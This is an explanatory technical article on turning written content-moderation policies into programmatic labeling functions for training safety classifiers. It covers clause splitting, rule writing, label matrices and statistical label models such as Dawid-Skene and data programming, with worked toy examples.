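# Encoding content policies as programmatic labeling functions for safety classifiers

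## Content policies, safety classifiers and the labels that connect them

A content policy is a written document that sets out what content a service prohibits, what it allows and which exceptions apply. A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that decides, in production, whether an item such as a post, a comment or a chatbot's reply violates that policy. The classifier learns from examples labeled "violating" or "allowed". People can label these examples by hand or ask a large language model (LLM) to do it. A third method, called programmatic weak supervision, is to write the policy's clauses as small programs, have each program label the items it applies to, and combine those labels statistically. This method is attractive for safety work because the rules stay visible, so a team can edit a program and run it again when the policy changes.

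### What a policy contains

Content policies are more like statutes than lists of bad words, because they contain definitions, conditions and exceptions. Meta's *Bullying and Harassment* policy has four tiers of protection, which depend on who the target is. Everyone, including celebrities, is protected from calls for self-injury. Private adults are also protected from negative claims about their character or ability, but only if they report the post themselves and the claim is not a criminal allegation or part of a business review. The policy defines "public figure" to include national officials, people with over a million followers and people who receive substantial news coverage. Users may share abuse if they clearly do so to condemn it or draw attention to it.

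YouTube's *Harassment & cyberbullying policies* list exceptions in a separate section. These exceptions cover debates about powerful officials and chief executives, scripted performances such as satire, and material that shows harassment to raise awareness of it. YouTube deliberately words them loosely, saying that it "may" allow such content, and warns that they are not a license to harass. Each prohibition, definition or exception in such a document is a clause.

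A much smaller harassment policy, with four clauses, is enough to show most of the difficulties:

- Prohibited: insults aimed at a private person.
- Prohibited: threats.
- Allowed: quoting abuse in order to report it.
- Allowed: criticism of a public figure's professional conduct.

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes how Cisco wrote a harassment specification of over 300 lines by merging a public description, a workbook for human reviewers and a prompt embedded in code. The three sources contradicted one another on whether criticism of a public figure's professional performance counts as harassment, so the team had to debate the point and write down a ruling.

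### What the classifier does

People post billions of items a day on Facebook and Instagram, far more than any workforce could read. For most types of violation, automated systems find more than 90% of the content Meta acts on before any user reports it, according to Meta's *How technology detects violations*. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a model that predicts whether an item is, say, hate speech, and a different system that then decides whether to delete the item, demote it or send it to a human reviewer. In the narrow sense, "classifier" means only the model that makes the prediction.

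Chatbots use a similar but faster arrangement. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one classifier that checks the user's prompt and another that checks the reply as the chatbot produces it. The second makes a new prediction at every token (a word or piece of a word), so the system can stop a harmful answer partway through. Concerns about the quality of such classifiers can also delay a product's release. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers.

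Most safety classifiers never receive the policy as input, though policy-conditioned classifiers take the policy text together with the item. Training adjusts the model until its predictions match the labels, so the model can't learn what the labels leave out. Suppose a policy has an exception for public figures, but the people labeling posts forget it and mark angry complaints about a senator as violating. The classifier will then remove such complaints, however carefully the exception is worded.

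Berlin and Swanda gave four annotators the full Cisco specifications for three categories of harm, then examined the 91 cases in which the human majority and the LLM majority disagreed about a user's intent. One recurring human error was to flag political criticism of public figures, or death threats with no identifiable target, without working through the decision rules in the specifications.

### Three sources of labels

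Labels traditionally come from human annotators. Meta trains its technology on every decision its reviewers make. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), it announces a gradual move to enforcement led by AI, but says people will still write the policies, train the models and make the hardest decisions. Human labeling is slow, and annotators disagree. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) surveys evidence that annotators agree only moderately about implicit abuse and that their judgments vary with their psychological traits. Detailed instructions don't eliminate the disagreement. In the Cisco study, panels of three annotators working from the same specification were not unanimous on 301 of every 1,000 conversations when labeling for nonviolent crime, compared with 43 for harassment.

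An LLM label is a large language model's direct judgment of an item, usually made with a definition or the whole policy in the prompt. Three LLMs working from the Cisco specifications disagreed on 84 of every 1,000 conversations for nonviolent crime and 38 for harassment, so for harassment they agreed only slightly more often than people did. Agreement is also weaker evidence than accuracy, since models can make the same mistakes. Kath and colleagues report that some older models labeled too little content abusive and others too much, and that changing the prompt can change a model's label for the same sentence. Still, LLM labeling is fast and now common, often combined with other labels. The training data for *GLiGuard* (2026), a safety classifier, combine human labels for whether a prompt or reply is safe with GPT-4.1 labels for the type of harm. Some developers also have an LLM write the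 examples, so that each example comes with a label. *Constitutional Classifiers* does this from a written list of prohibited and permitted content, as does *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), whose list also names legitimate contexts to preserve, such as journalism and victim support.

Labeling functions are the third source of labels. A labeling function, or rule, is a program that takes an item and returns "violating" or "allowed", or abstains when the rule does not apply. One rule might search for insulting words, another for quotation marks near the word "reported". A single rule is not expected to be right every time. Rules can also use more than keywords. *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision* (Zhang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) lists databases, existing models, off-the-shelf software and individual crowd workers among the things that developers have turned into labeling functions.

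The case for the third source rests largely on the complaint that LLM labels are opaque, meaning that the reason for a label is not stored in a form that someone can inspect, edit and rerun. *The ALCHEmist* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) calls datasets labeled by LLMs "static and challenging to audit". Users cannot inspect a model they access over the internet, its explanations may be unreliable, and a small change in the specification means paying to label everything again. Labeling 7,569 items with GPT-4 cost over $1,200, while using it to write ten labeling programs cost about $0.70.

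Suppose the post "The minister lied to parliament" is wrongly labeled as violating. If a rule caused the error, a developer can find the line that treats "lied" as an insult, delete it, rerun the program and list every vote that changed. If an LLM caused it, the developer has a prompt, an answer and perhaps an explanation. Rewording the prompt may well fix this post, but it may also change the labels of other posts, and the developer would have to query the model again to find out which.

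Berlin and Swanda would dispute part of this complaint. They call their LLM labels auditable because a single document contains every ruling, and anyone can read and amend it. That answers much of the complaint, but the step from the document to a particular label remains hidden. They concede that on borderline cases the same model with the same document can give different labels on different runs. Opacity is therefore a matter of degree, and labeling functions do not eliminate it, because the classifier trained on their labels is usually a neural network too.

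### From clauses to classifier

The programmatic method has four steps. First, someone divides the policy into clauses. Second, developers write one or more labeling functions for each clause. Third, they run all the functions over a large collection of unlabeled items to produce a label matrix, which is a table of votes with one row per item and one column per function. The toy example below uses one simple rule for each clause of the harassment policy.

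| Post | Insulting words | Threatening phrases | Quotation plus "reported" | Politician plus work terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dana, you pathetic idiot" | violating | abstain | abstain | abstain |
| "He wrote 'you pathetic idiot', so I reported him" | violating | abstain | allowed | abstain |
| "The senator handled the budget like an idiot" | violating | abstain | abstain | allowed |
| "I will find you and hurt you" | abstain | violating | abstain | abstain |
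| "See you all on Saturday" | abstain | abstain | abstain | abstain |

A function's coverage is the share of items it votes on, so the rule for insulting words has a coverage of 60% here. Two functions conflict when they vote differently on the same item, as in the second and third rows. Counting votes cannot resolve those conflicts because each side has one vote.

The third step handles such cases with a label model, a statistical model that estimates the accuracy of each labeling function from the label matrix alone and then combines the votes, giving more weight to the more accurate functions. For each item, it outputs a probabilistic label, an estimate of the probability that the item violates the policy. If the label model estimates that the quotation rule is much more accurate than the word list, the second post will get a probability well below one half. Many label models assume conditional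 independence, which means that once the true label is known, the functions err independently. Two word lists copied from the same source would break this assumption.

In the fourth step, developers train the safety classifier on the items and their probabilistic labels. They could run the rules in production instead, but the rules don't label many items, such as the last post in the table. A trained classifier labels every item and may pick up patterns that no rule covers, such as an insult missing from the word list. The method replaces hand labeling for training, but the team still needs some gold labels to test whether the classifier has learned such patterns. Gold labels are labels the team treats as correct, usually because experts reviewed the items.

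The word "programmatic" separates this method from the broader sense of "weak supervision", which some writers use for any training with scarce or imperfect labels. The broader sense includes semi-supervised learning, in which a model needs a small set of clean labels and extends them to a large unlabeled set, for instance by assuming that similar items share a label. Zhang and colleagues distinguish this from programmatic weak supervision, in which people supply rules and the training labels come from the rules' votes. A team can use both, but only the rules can express a policy's clauses in a form that a policy writer could check.

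### Where the idea came from

The method combines two older lines of work. One is distant supervision, in which researchers label text automatically by matching it against a database of known facts. To find sentences about marriages, for example, a program can mark every sentence that names both members of a known married couple. This takes little manual work, but it mislabels sentences that name both spouses without mentioning their marriage.

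The other line of research began with the problem of unreliable human labelers. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method that uses the pattern of agreement among labelers to estimate each one's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. Researchers later applied similar models to crowdsourcing, where thousands of strangers label data for small payments.

*Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "labeling function" for a distant-supervision rule, a keyword pattern or any other program that labels data, and treated each function like a crowd worker of unknown reliability. When the functions err independently, the paper's model is equivalent to a basic crowdsourcing model. However, data programming has a few functions that each label many items, whereas crowdsourcing usually has many workers who each label a few. The method also lets users declare that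 two functions depend on each other, for instance that one corrects the mistakes of another. This is roughly how an exception relates to a prohibition in a content policy.

On tasks of extracting relations from genomics, pharmacogenomics and news texts, their method beat a distant-supervision baseline by an average of 2.34 points of F1, a score out of 100 that balances missed cases against false alarms. The gain is useful but not huge, and none of the tasks involved content moderation. However, one of their motives closely fits moderation, because they wanted a method for applications whose specifications keep changing, and content policies change often. A policy change differs from content drift, in which the policy stays the same but people start posting different things.

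The method may also work less well for harassment than for genomics, because whether a post is harassment depends on what the policy's writers decided, while whether a gene causes a disease is a fact about the world. It is therefore an open question how much of a clause's meaning a program can capture, and whether agreement among rules indicates accuracy when one person wrote them all with the same blind spots. When an exception overrides a prohibition, the conflict between their rules may not be something to resolve statistically. It is also unclear whether a classifier trained on the rules' votes outperforms the rules themselves or a classifier trained on a modest number of gold labels. LLMs call the need for this approach into question, since they can now apply a 300-line policy directly and can also write the rules. If explicit rules are still worth using, the most likely reasons, both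 testable, are that they make labels easier to update after a policy change and easier to trace when someone appeals a decision.

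## Translating policy clauses into labeling functions

Writing a policy's clauses as programs starts with deciding where each clause begins and ends, which is a big job for a real policy. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted 3,014 words in Bluesky's moderation policy, 9,412 in X's, 10,643 in TikTok's and 26,298 in Meta's. Even Bluesky's came to 177 separate rules. Of these, 78 came from Hive, the company whose software applies six of Bluesky's labels, because Bluesky doesn't publish the instructions it gives its human moderators.

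To translate a policy into labeling functions, the developer splits it into clauses that each cover one concern, merges duplicates, lists the observable signs that each clause applies, writes a rule that votes only when those signs are present, and records the clause's number with the rule.

Majumdar and colleagues asked two open models to cite the rules behind their decisions on 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already labeled, and 40% of the rules were never cited by either model. A team could reasonably start by writing labeling functions for the clauses that come up often, though a rarely cited clause may still decide an appeal.

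### Splitting the document

*RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a benchmark for models that moderate images with text, defines an atomic rule as the smallest condition that someone can check against the evidence without losing its meaning for the decision. This definition can guide how small to make a clause, though it is easy to neglect the requirement that the clause keep its meaning.

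The best evidence that splitting a policy is worth the effort comes from LinkedIn. In *Content Moderation for Evolving Policies using Binary Question Answering*, Mullick, Bhambhani and colleagues (2023) object to the common industry practice of treating a policy as a "single atomic concept", because a classifier trained that way has to infer every distinction in the policy from labeled examples. They assembled a commercial-spam policy with 17 themes, such as cryptocurrency, prescription drugs and human organs, and had five reviewers agree on a yes-or-no question for each. A further, general question is whether the post promotes or sells illegal or regulated goods. A post is spam if the answer is yes to both the general question and at least one theme question.

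They then fine-tuned language models to answer the questions. Each model receives one question and the post, and separate logic combines the answers, so a policy team can add a theme without changing the model. To save computing, the system asks the general question first and asks the other 17 only if the answer is yes.

They measured recall at 95% precision, the share of violating posts the system catches when it is set so that 95% of the posts it flags are violations. Compared with an ordinary classifier, average recall across four language models rose from 41% to 48% on spam and from 79% to 86% on hate speech. They also simulated a policy change by removing the eight rarest spam themes from the training data and then testing on those themes. Average recall on them rose from 11% to 34%, but much of the gain came from one model, which reached 70%. The other three gained about 10 points on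 average.

The hate-speech test also included 116 posts that were hateful without attacking anyone for a protected trait such as race or religion. The ordinary classifier wrongly flagged 71% of them and the question-based system 40%, which is much better but still poor. The results suggest that a policy is easier to apply when it is split into parts, but they don't show that labeling functions work, because these systems learned from labeled posts.

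The same study splits one rule too far. Its hate-speech policy prohibits hateful content that targets a trait, but it uses separate questions for whether the post is hateful and whether it mentions, say, immigration status, which loses the link between the hate and the trait. A reader could correctly answer yes to both questions for "This idiot kept my deposit, and now he lectures us about immigrants," although the post attacks nobody for being an immigrant.

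In *Explainable Abuse Detection as Intent Classification and Slot Filling*, Calabrese, Ross and Lapata (2022) offer a format that can preserve the link between a trait and an attack. They represent a policy as intents, which are roughly the kinds of abusive act, and slots, which are the parts of a post that fill the roles in that act, such as the person under attack. They annotated 3,535 posts this way. The slots tie the trait to the attack, but annotating them takes more work than giving a yes-or-no label.

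Splitting by hand takes time, and an LLM can do some of it. For *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to extract over 1,000 rules from more than 150 policy documents, including those of social media platforms, to generate test cases for safety classifiers. They used one prompt to get a numbered list of everything the document explicitly prohibits, and another to break compound rules into single-concern rules, merge those that overlap, group them into risk categories and standardize the wording.

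The opening prompt asks only what users must not do, so it misses clauses that permit something unless the model folds them into a prohibition. Applied to the four-clause harassment policy, it would probably return insults and threats and drop the other half. The later prompt tells the model not to omit any safety concept from the list it receives, but the missing clauses are not on that list. For finance documents, Kang and colleagues also fed in two pages at a time, which can separate a definition from a prohibition that depends on it many pages later. These gaps may not matter much for a benchmark of violations, but a team writing labeling functions would need to ask for exceptions and definitions explicitly.

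### Merging duplicates

Long policies repeat prohibitions, and two rules for the same prohibition would give it two votes. Lu and colleagues started with 186 statements from the policies of Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok. They discarded statements outside the benchmark's scope and merged equivalent ones, leaving 24 statements that contained 93 atomic rules.

Merging is risky because two statements can look alike but differ in a condition. *ShieldAgent* (2025), which converts safety policies into logical rules for supervising AI agents, uses a merging prompt that requires the new rules to preserve the logic and intent of all the old ones. That is the right standard, although a prompt can't guarantee that the model meets it. If the sources contradict each other, as Cisco's three harassment documents did, they can't be merged until the policy's owners resolve the contradiction.

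Teams also merge clauses that their tools can't tell apart. Mullick and colleagues put ethnicity, national origin, religious affiliation and immigration status into one question because language models kept confusing them. This does no harm as long as the policy treats all four alike. If the policy later protects immigration status differently, the team will have to undo the merger, so a merged clause should list the numbers of all the original clauses.

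Splitting the toy policy produces four clauses with no duplicates: H1 (insults aimed at a private person), H2 (threats), H3 (quoting abuse in order to report it) and H4 (criticism of a public figure's professional conduct). H1 and H4 depend on the distinction between private people and public figures, but the policy defines neither, so the developer has to ask the policy team. The answer becomes a fifth clause, H5, which defines a public figure as a national office-holder or someone with over a million followers, and a private person as anyone else.

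### From signs to programs

Next, the developer looks for signs that a clause applies and that a program could detect. For H1, a sign might be an insulting word near "you" or a username. For H3, it might be quotation marks or the post's location on a board for reporting other users. Some signs come from knowing the policy and others from reading real posts. Zhang and colleagues describe experts searching a small sample of the data, called a development set, for patterns they hadn't thought of. People who aren't engineers can write the rules, as moderators did at the Dutch online shop bol.com, and so can LLMs.

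Here are six rules for the harassment policy, in pseudocode:

```
insult_words      H1        word pattern
    if a word from INSULTS is within 5 words of "you" or a @username
        return VIOLATING
    return ABSTAIN

threat_words      H2        word pattern
    if text contains "I will" or "I'll" + (find, hurt, kill) + "you"
        return VIOLATING
    return ABSTAIN

threat_score      H2        existing model
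    if threat_model(text) > 0.9
        return VIOLATING
    return ABSTAIN

report_board      H3        metadata
    if item.board = "Report a user"
        return ALLOWED
    return ABSTAIN

quotes_abuse      H3        narrow LLM question
    if text contains quotation marks
       and LLM("Does the writer quote someone else's words in order
                to complain about them? Yes, no or unclear.") = "yes"
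        return ALLOWED
    return ABSTAIN

official_work     H4, H5    knowledge-base lookup
    if text names a person in OFFICE_HOLDERS
       and text contains a word from WORK_TERMS
        return ALLOWED
    return ABSTAIN
```

The clause numbers beside the names take little effort to write, and they let someone who edits clause H4 next year find the programs that depend on it.

The LLM question is deliberately limited to one fact that matters to H3, rather than whether the post violates the policy, so a wrong answer affects one vote among several.

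The knowledge-base rule, `official_work`, covers only half of the definition in H5, because a list of office-holders doesn't cover people with a million followers. A separate rule could identify them from account data. Several small rules are often better than one large one, since the label model can then estimate the accuracy of each separately. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017), the paper behind the best-known software for this method, extends this idea with generators that create many rules from a single resource. In the paper's example, a medical database lists some chemicals as causing a disease and others as treating it, and the generator makes a separate function for each subset because the subsets may not be equally reliable.

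### Coverage, overlap and conflict

Running the six rules on six posts gives the label matrix below, where V means "violating", A means "allowed" and a dash means the rule abstained. The second post is on the reporting board, and the threat model scores only the fourth post above 0.9.

| Post | insult_words | threat_words | threat_score | report_board | quotes_abuse | official_work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
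| 1. "@dana you pathetic idiot" | V | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2. "He wrote 'you pathetic idiot' to me" | V | – | – | A | A | – |
| 3. "Senator Ruiz, you idiot, you wrecked the budget" | V | – | – | – | – | A |
| 4. "I will find you and hurt you" | – | V | V | – | – | – |
| 5. "I'll kill you if you spoil the ending" | – | V | – | – | – | – |
| 6. "Lovely house. Shame if it burned down." | – | – | – | – | – | – |

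Developers usually check coverage, overlap and conflict before they trust such a matrix. Snorkel's documentation defines each statistic for a single rule and for the whole dataset. A rule's overlap is the share of all items on which it and at least one other rule vote, and its conflict is the share on which it and at least one other rule cast different votes. A rule's conflict therefore can't exceed its overlap, which can't exceed its coverage. For the dataset, coverage is the share of items with at least one vote, overlap is the share with at least two, and conflict is the share with votes that disagree.

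| | Coverage | Overlap | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| insult_words | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| threat_words | 33% | 17% | 0% |
| threat_score | 17% | 17% | 0% |
| report_board | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| quotes_abuse | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| official_work | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Whole dataset | 83% | 50% | 33% |

These figures don't measure accuracy. `threat_words` has no conflicts, yet one of its two votes is wrong, because the fifth post is a joke about a film and no other rule votes against it. `insult_words` conflicts with another rule on two of its three votes, but one of those conflicts is intentional. The developer left the "private person" condition of H1 out of `insult_words` and relied on `official_work` to vote the other way on posts about senators.

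Making rules more specific can reduce conflict, but it usually reduces coverage too. *Utilizing Weak Supervision To Generate Indonesian Conservation Dataset* (2023) did this with rules for the sentiment of articles. Conflict fell from 32% of coverage to 2.9%, and coverage also fell. For a content policy, I would be wary of treating that ratio as a target, because the quickest way to lower it here is to delete the three rules for allowed content, which would remove the policy's exceptions.

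### Why most rules vote one way

Each of the six rules either returns one kind of vote or abstains, which is the normal pattern. Snorkel AI's *Introduction to labeling functions (LFs)* describes each function as working on a single class, and a Snorkel workshop notebook calls such functions "unipolar".

This is because H1 makes an insult a violation, but a post without an insult may still be a threat. If `insult_words` returned "allowed" whenever it found no insult, its coverage would rise to 100%, and conflict across the dataset would double to 67%. It would wrongly vote to allow the explicit threat in post 4 and the veiled threat in post 6, and no other function would vote on post 6.

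There is also a statistical reason, which is that the label model Ratner and colleagues describe learns one accuracy for each function, whichever way it votes. A function that checks for listed insults might be right in half of its "violating" votes and nearly all of its "allowed" votes, so a single accuracy would be wrong for both.

A rule can vote for either label if each vote rests on positive evidence. In an example from Ratner and colleagues, a function checks for the word "causes" between a chemical and a disease. It votes true if the chemical comes first, false if the disease comes first, and abstains if the word is missing.

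One-way voting leaves too few "allowed" votes, because policies mostly describe what they prohibit and the classifier also needs examples of ordinary posts. Neeraj (2020), in *Data Labeling using Weak Supervision*, wrote 15 rules to label over 200,000 online comments as toxic or non-toxic. Twelve of them vote only "non-toxic", based on signs such as a link, an email address or the word "thanks". These signs may be good predictors, but no policy permits a comment because it contains a link. Such rules should carry the note "no clause" so that nobody later mistakes them for policy.

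### Are the rules just keyword lists?

Critics of rule-based moderation often have keyword lists in mind, and Neeraj's results show how inaccurate these lists can be. A list of 458 bad words voted on 29% of about 11,000 comments with known labels and was right only 22% of the time. A profanity detector that also recognizes disguised spellings voted on 8% of the comments and was right 62% of the time.

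The code also contains mistakes. The rule for "please" searches for the abbreviation "pl" anywhere in the text, so it fires on "people" and "explain", which is probably why it voted on 40% of the comments. It was still right 94% of the time, but that is less impressive because even among comments containing a listed bad word, 78% were non-toxic. The mistake takes only a minute to find in the program, but someone has to read the program to find it.

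Majumdar and colleagues call existing automated moderation brittle. They report that Bluesky's system caught only 12% of the unsafe posts in a random sample, while the best models they tested caught 67%. But the sample contained just 27 unsafe posts, and Bluesky's system combines Hive's software with human moderators, so the result is weak evidence about labeling functions.

*Snorkel DryBell* (Bach, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018) describes three Google projects in which developers used much more than word lists. It sorts their rules into four groups: facts about an item's source, patterns in its content, predictions of existing models, and relationships in a graph of entities. One developer used Google's Knowledge Graph, a large database of facts, to translate keywords into ten languages. Another used a topic model that was far too coarse to identify the topic of interest but could reliably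 rule out unrelated content, so the rule based on it assigned only negative labels.

The objection still has some force, because word patterns are easy to write and tend to supply many of the votes. They account for five of the nine in the toy matrix. Richer rules also make errors that are harder to inspect, since a developer can read a word list but not the reasons behind a threat score.

### Clauses that resist encoding

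Lu and colleagues sorted their 93 atomic rules by the evidence each one requires. Only 37 concern what is visible in the image or text. Another 24 depend on the setting, such as the audience, and 32 depend on the purpose of the post. So 60% of the rules depend on something other than the content itself. Such rules are clearly common, but the exact share means little because of how the researchers selected the rules. They chose policy areas with many exceptions, which raises the share, and excluded rules that require a user's history, which may lower it.

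Using a model as a labeling function gives only limited help with clauses about purpose. LLaVAGuard, a model trained for safety work, had an F1 score of 83.7 out of 100 for identifying which content rules applied to a case, but 35.9 for rules about purpose. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 82.8 on content rules and 67.4 on purpose rules, a smaller gap but still a wide one.

Intent is obviously difficult to encode. H3 allows someone to quote abuse "in order to report it", but a program that detects the quotation can't detect why the user included it. A user who reposts an insult with the comment "look what he called her" may be condemning it or enjoying it. Irony causes a similar problem, since the wording of the joke about the film exactly matches that of a threat.

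Context outside the item poses a different problem, which can sometimes be solved. For some claims about private adults, Meta requires that the target report the post. A labeling function can't determine this from the text, but a metadata rule could easily check the platform's records. If two friends always insult each other affectionately, the evidence may be in their earlier messages, but the developer may have no right to use those, and there is no record at all if the friends are joking about something that happened at school.

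Vague terms are even harder to translate. Suppose a policy prohibits "gratuitous" images of injury, and a developer substitutes a test for visible blood in a post with no caption. That rule would flag a war photographer who posts without comment and miss someone who adds a long, gloating caption. Deciding whether an image is gratuitous requires judging whether it serves a purpose, and the drafters may have left the term open deliberately, as YouTube did with its exceptions. The developer's rule replaces that judgment with a fixed test that nobody on the policy team approved.

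Every such proxy makes errors in both directions, and the clause number beside it can hide them. "Senator Ruiz is too ugly to give a speech" names an office-holder and contains a work term, so `official_work` votes to allow it and cites H4, although the post isn't about professional conduct. An auditor who saw only the citation would think the system had applied the exception. Listing the clause requirements that the program doesn't check next to each rule would help. Users can also learn the proxy, and some will add quotation marks to an insult if that makes it more likely to stay up.

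The alternative is to write no rule and let the other rules vote or abstain. Lu and colleagues similarly told human annotators not to force a label onto a case that depended on unseen intent or private history. But posts whose label depends on purpose, irony or a vague term then receive either no votes or only the votes of cruder rules, so the classifier learns least about the clauses that need the most judgment. A team will probably still need people to label examples for those clauses by hand.

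## Estimating each rule's accuracy from agreements and disagreements

The rules `insult_words` and `official_work` conflict on the post "Senator Ruiz, you idiot, you wrecked the budget". To resolve the conflict, the label model needs an estimate of how often each rule is right. Label models base this estimate on how often the rules agree with one another across the whole label matrix. A team could instead get an estimate by checking both rules against a few hundred gold labels.

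Agreement between rules is evidence of their accuracy. If two rules both match the true label most of the time, they will usually match each other, whereas two rules that guess at random will agree on about half the items. But one pair's agreement rate isn't enough to determine how accurate each rule is. A rate of 62% could come from two rules that are each right about 75% of the time, or from one that is right 98% of the time and another that is right only about 62% of the time. A third rule makes it possible to tell these cases apart.

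### Error rates without the right answers

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, started from patient records in which several doctors may record different answers from the same patient and the true answer is unknown. Their model gives each doctor a table of error rates, which contains the probability of each recorded answer given each true answer. With only two labels, two numbers determine the whole table. A labeler's sensitivity is the share of violating items labeled "violating", and specificity is the share of allowed items labeled "allowed". The model's other unknown is the base rate, the share of all items that violate the policy.

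Anyone who had the true labels could count each labeler's errors. Anyone who had the error rates and the base rate could use Bayes' rule to work out how probable each label is. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm starts with neither and alternates between the two calculations:

1. Guess the labels, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and calculate the base rate and each labeler's error rates.
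3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each item is violating.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

A labeler who often disagrees with the others gets a higher error rate in step 2, so her votes count for less in step 3. That may change some of the labels, which changes the other labelers' error rates.

Dawid and Skene call EM "slow but sure". It is sure in that no round makes the observed votes less probable under the model. However, Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) warn in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* that EM often stops at a local maximum, an answer that no small change would improve, though a very different answer would fit better. A poor majority vote in step 1 can cause this.

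The weights depend on how informative a labeler's labels are, not just on how often she agrees with others. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, describe a labeler who gives the same label 90% of the time, whatever the item. She may often agree with her colleagues, but her labels carry no information, so they have no effect on the result. A strongly biased labeler can still be useful. If she flags far too many posts but misses almost no violations, her rare "allowed" labels are strong evidence that a post is allowed.

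Researchers now use the same method on LLM labels. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends it when several models label the same items and each may have its own bias. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) uses it to combine the labels of two LLMs, but two raters' votes alone can't determine all the model's unknowns. Even with just two possible labels, the votes provide only three independent figures, because the shares of the four possible combinations must add up to 100%. The model has five unknowns: two error rates for each rater and the base rate. With three raters, there are seven figures and seven unknowns. The GitHub study started EM from 400 human labels, which probably supplied much of the missing information.

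### Adding abstentions

Unlike the doctors, most labeling functions have nothing to report on most items. In *Data Programming*, Ratner and colleagues therefore gave each rule two parameters: its coverage, β, and its accuracy, α, which is the probability that a vote is right. For any item, a rule does one of three things:

- It votes correctly, with probability βα.
- It votes incorrectly, with probability β(1 − α).
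- It abstains, with probability 1 − β.

The model assumes conditional independence, so for a given true label, the probability of a row of the label matrix is the product of one such term for each rule. Since the true label is unknown, the model adds the products for "violating" and "allowed", each weighted by one half. The maximum-likelihood fit is the set of coverages and accuracies that makes the observed label matrix most probable. Ratner and colleagues found it with stochastic gradient descent, which goes through the rows and adjusts the parameters a little each time.

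Suppose that fitting the model to a large collection of posts gives accuracies of 0.6 for `insult_words`, 0.8 for `threat_words` and 0.9 for `official_work`. The odds that the post about Senator Ruiz is violating are then (0.6 / 0.4) × (0.1 / 0.9), or 1 to 6, which is a probability of 0.14, so the exception clearly outweighs the insult rule.

The other posts in the toy matrix show the model's limits. The joke about spoiling the ending gets a probability of 0.8 because only `threat_words` votes on it. The veiled threat about the house gets no votes, so its probability stays at 0.5. Abstentions don't change the probability because, in this model, a rule is equally likely to abstain on a violating item and on an allowed one.

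Agreement can be measured only on items where at least two rules vote, and such items can be rare. In the pharmacogenomics task that Ratner and colleagues tested, seven rules covered 7.7% of the items, and two or more of them voted on 0.35%. The collection contained roughly 1.7 million items, so that was still about 5,900. A team with 20,000 posts and the same overlap would have 70 such items.

### Three rules are enough

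Gradient descent gives an answer but doesn't make it obvious why one exists. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) presents a method simple enough to do by hand. Votes and labels are +1 for "violating" and −1 for "allowed", and we assume for now that every rule votes on every item. Multiplying a rule's vote *v* by the true label *Y* gives +1 when the rule is right and −1 when it is wrong. We call the average of this product *a*. A rule with an accuracy of 0.8 has *a* = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, a perfect rule has *a* = 1, and a coin toss has *a* = 0.

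Nobody can observe *a* directly, because it depends on the true label. But anyone can multiply the votes of two rules, which gives +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. Since *Y* × *Y* is always 1, putting the true label in twice changes nothing:

v₁v₂ = (v₁Y)(v₂Y)

If the two rules err independently, and each is as accurate on violating items as on allowed ones, the average of this product is the product of the two averages:

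average of v₁v₂ = a₁a₂

A third rule provides two more equations, for a₁a₃ and a₂a₃. Multiplying the two products that contain a₁ and dividing by the one that doesn't leaves a₁ squared:

a₁² = (a₁a₂)(a₁a₃) / (a₂a₃)

For example, three rules with accuracies of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 have *a* values of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8. A developer who doesn't know these values would see only the following figures.

| Pair of rules | Share of items on which they agree | Average product of votes |
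|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 62% | 0.24 |
| 1 and 3 | 74% | 0.48 |
| 2 and 3 | 66% | 0.32 |

For the first rule, a₁ = √(0.24 × 0.48 / 0.32) = √0.36 = 0.6, so its accuracy is (1 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.8. The same calculation gives accuracies of 0.7 and 0.9 for the second and third rules. Informally, the third rule comes out best because the other two each agree with it more often than they agree with each other, as the table shows.

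For rules that abstain, Fu and colleagues in effect count an abstention as 0, so *a* becomes the rule's coverage times (2 × accuracy − 1). A rule with an accuracy of 0.9 and a coverage of 10% has an *a* of only 0.08. The product of two such rules' votes averages 0.0064, and all the evidence for it comes from the 1% of items on which both vote.

The formula divides by an average product, so its estimates are unreliable when that product is small. With 10,000 items, the sampling error in an average product is about 0.01, which hardly matters for the figures in the table. But if rules 2 and 3 were each right only 55% of the time, their true average product would be 0.01, and the estimate for the first rule would divide by a number no larger than its own sampling error. Halving the *a* of the weakest rule multiplies Fu and colleagues' bound on the estimation error by 32.

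Having more rules helps because each rule then belongs to more triplets. With ten rules, each belongs to 36 triplets, and Fu and colleagues take the mean or median of the resulting estimates. When they instead used single triplets picked at random, performance fell by 23.8 points on average.

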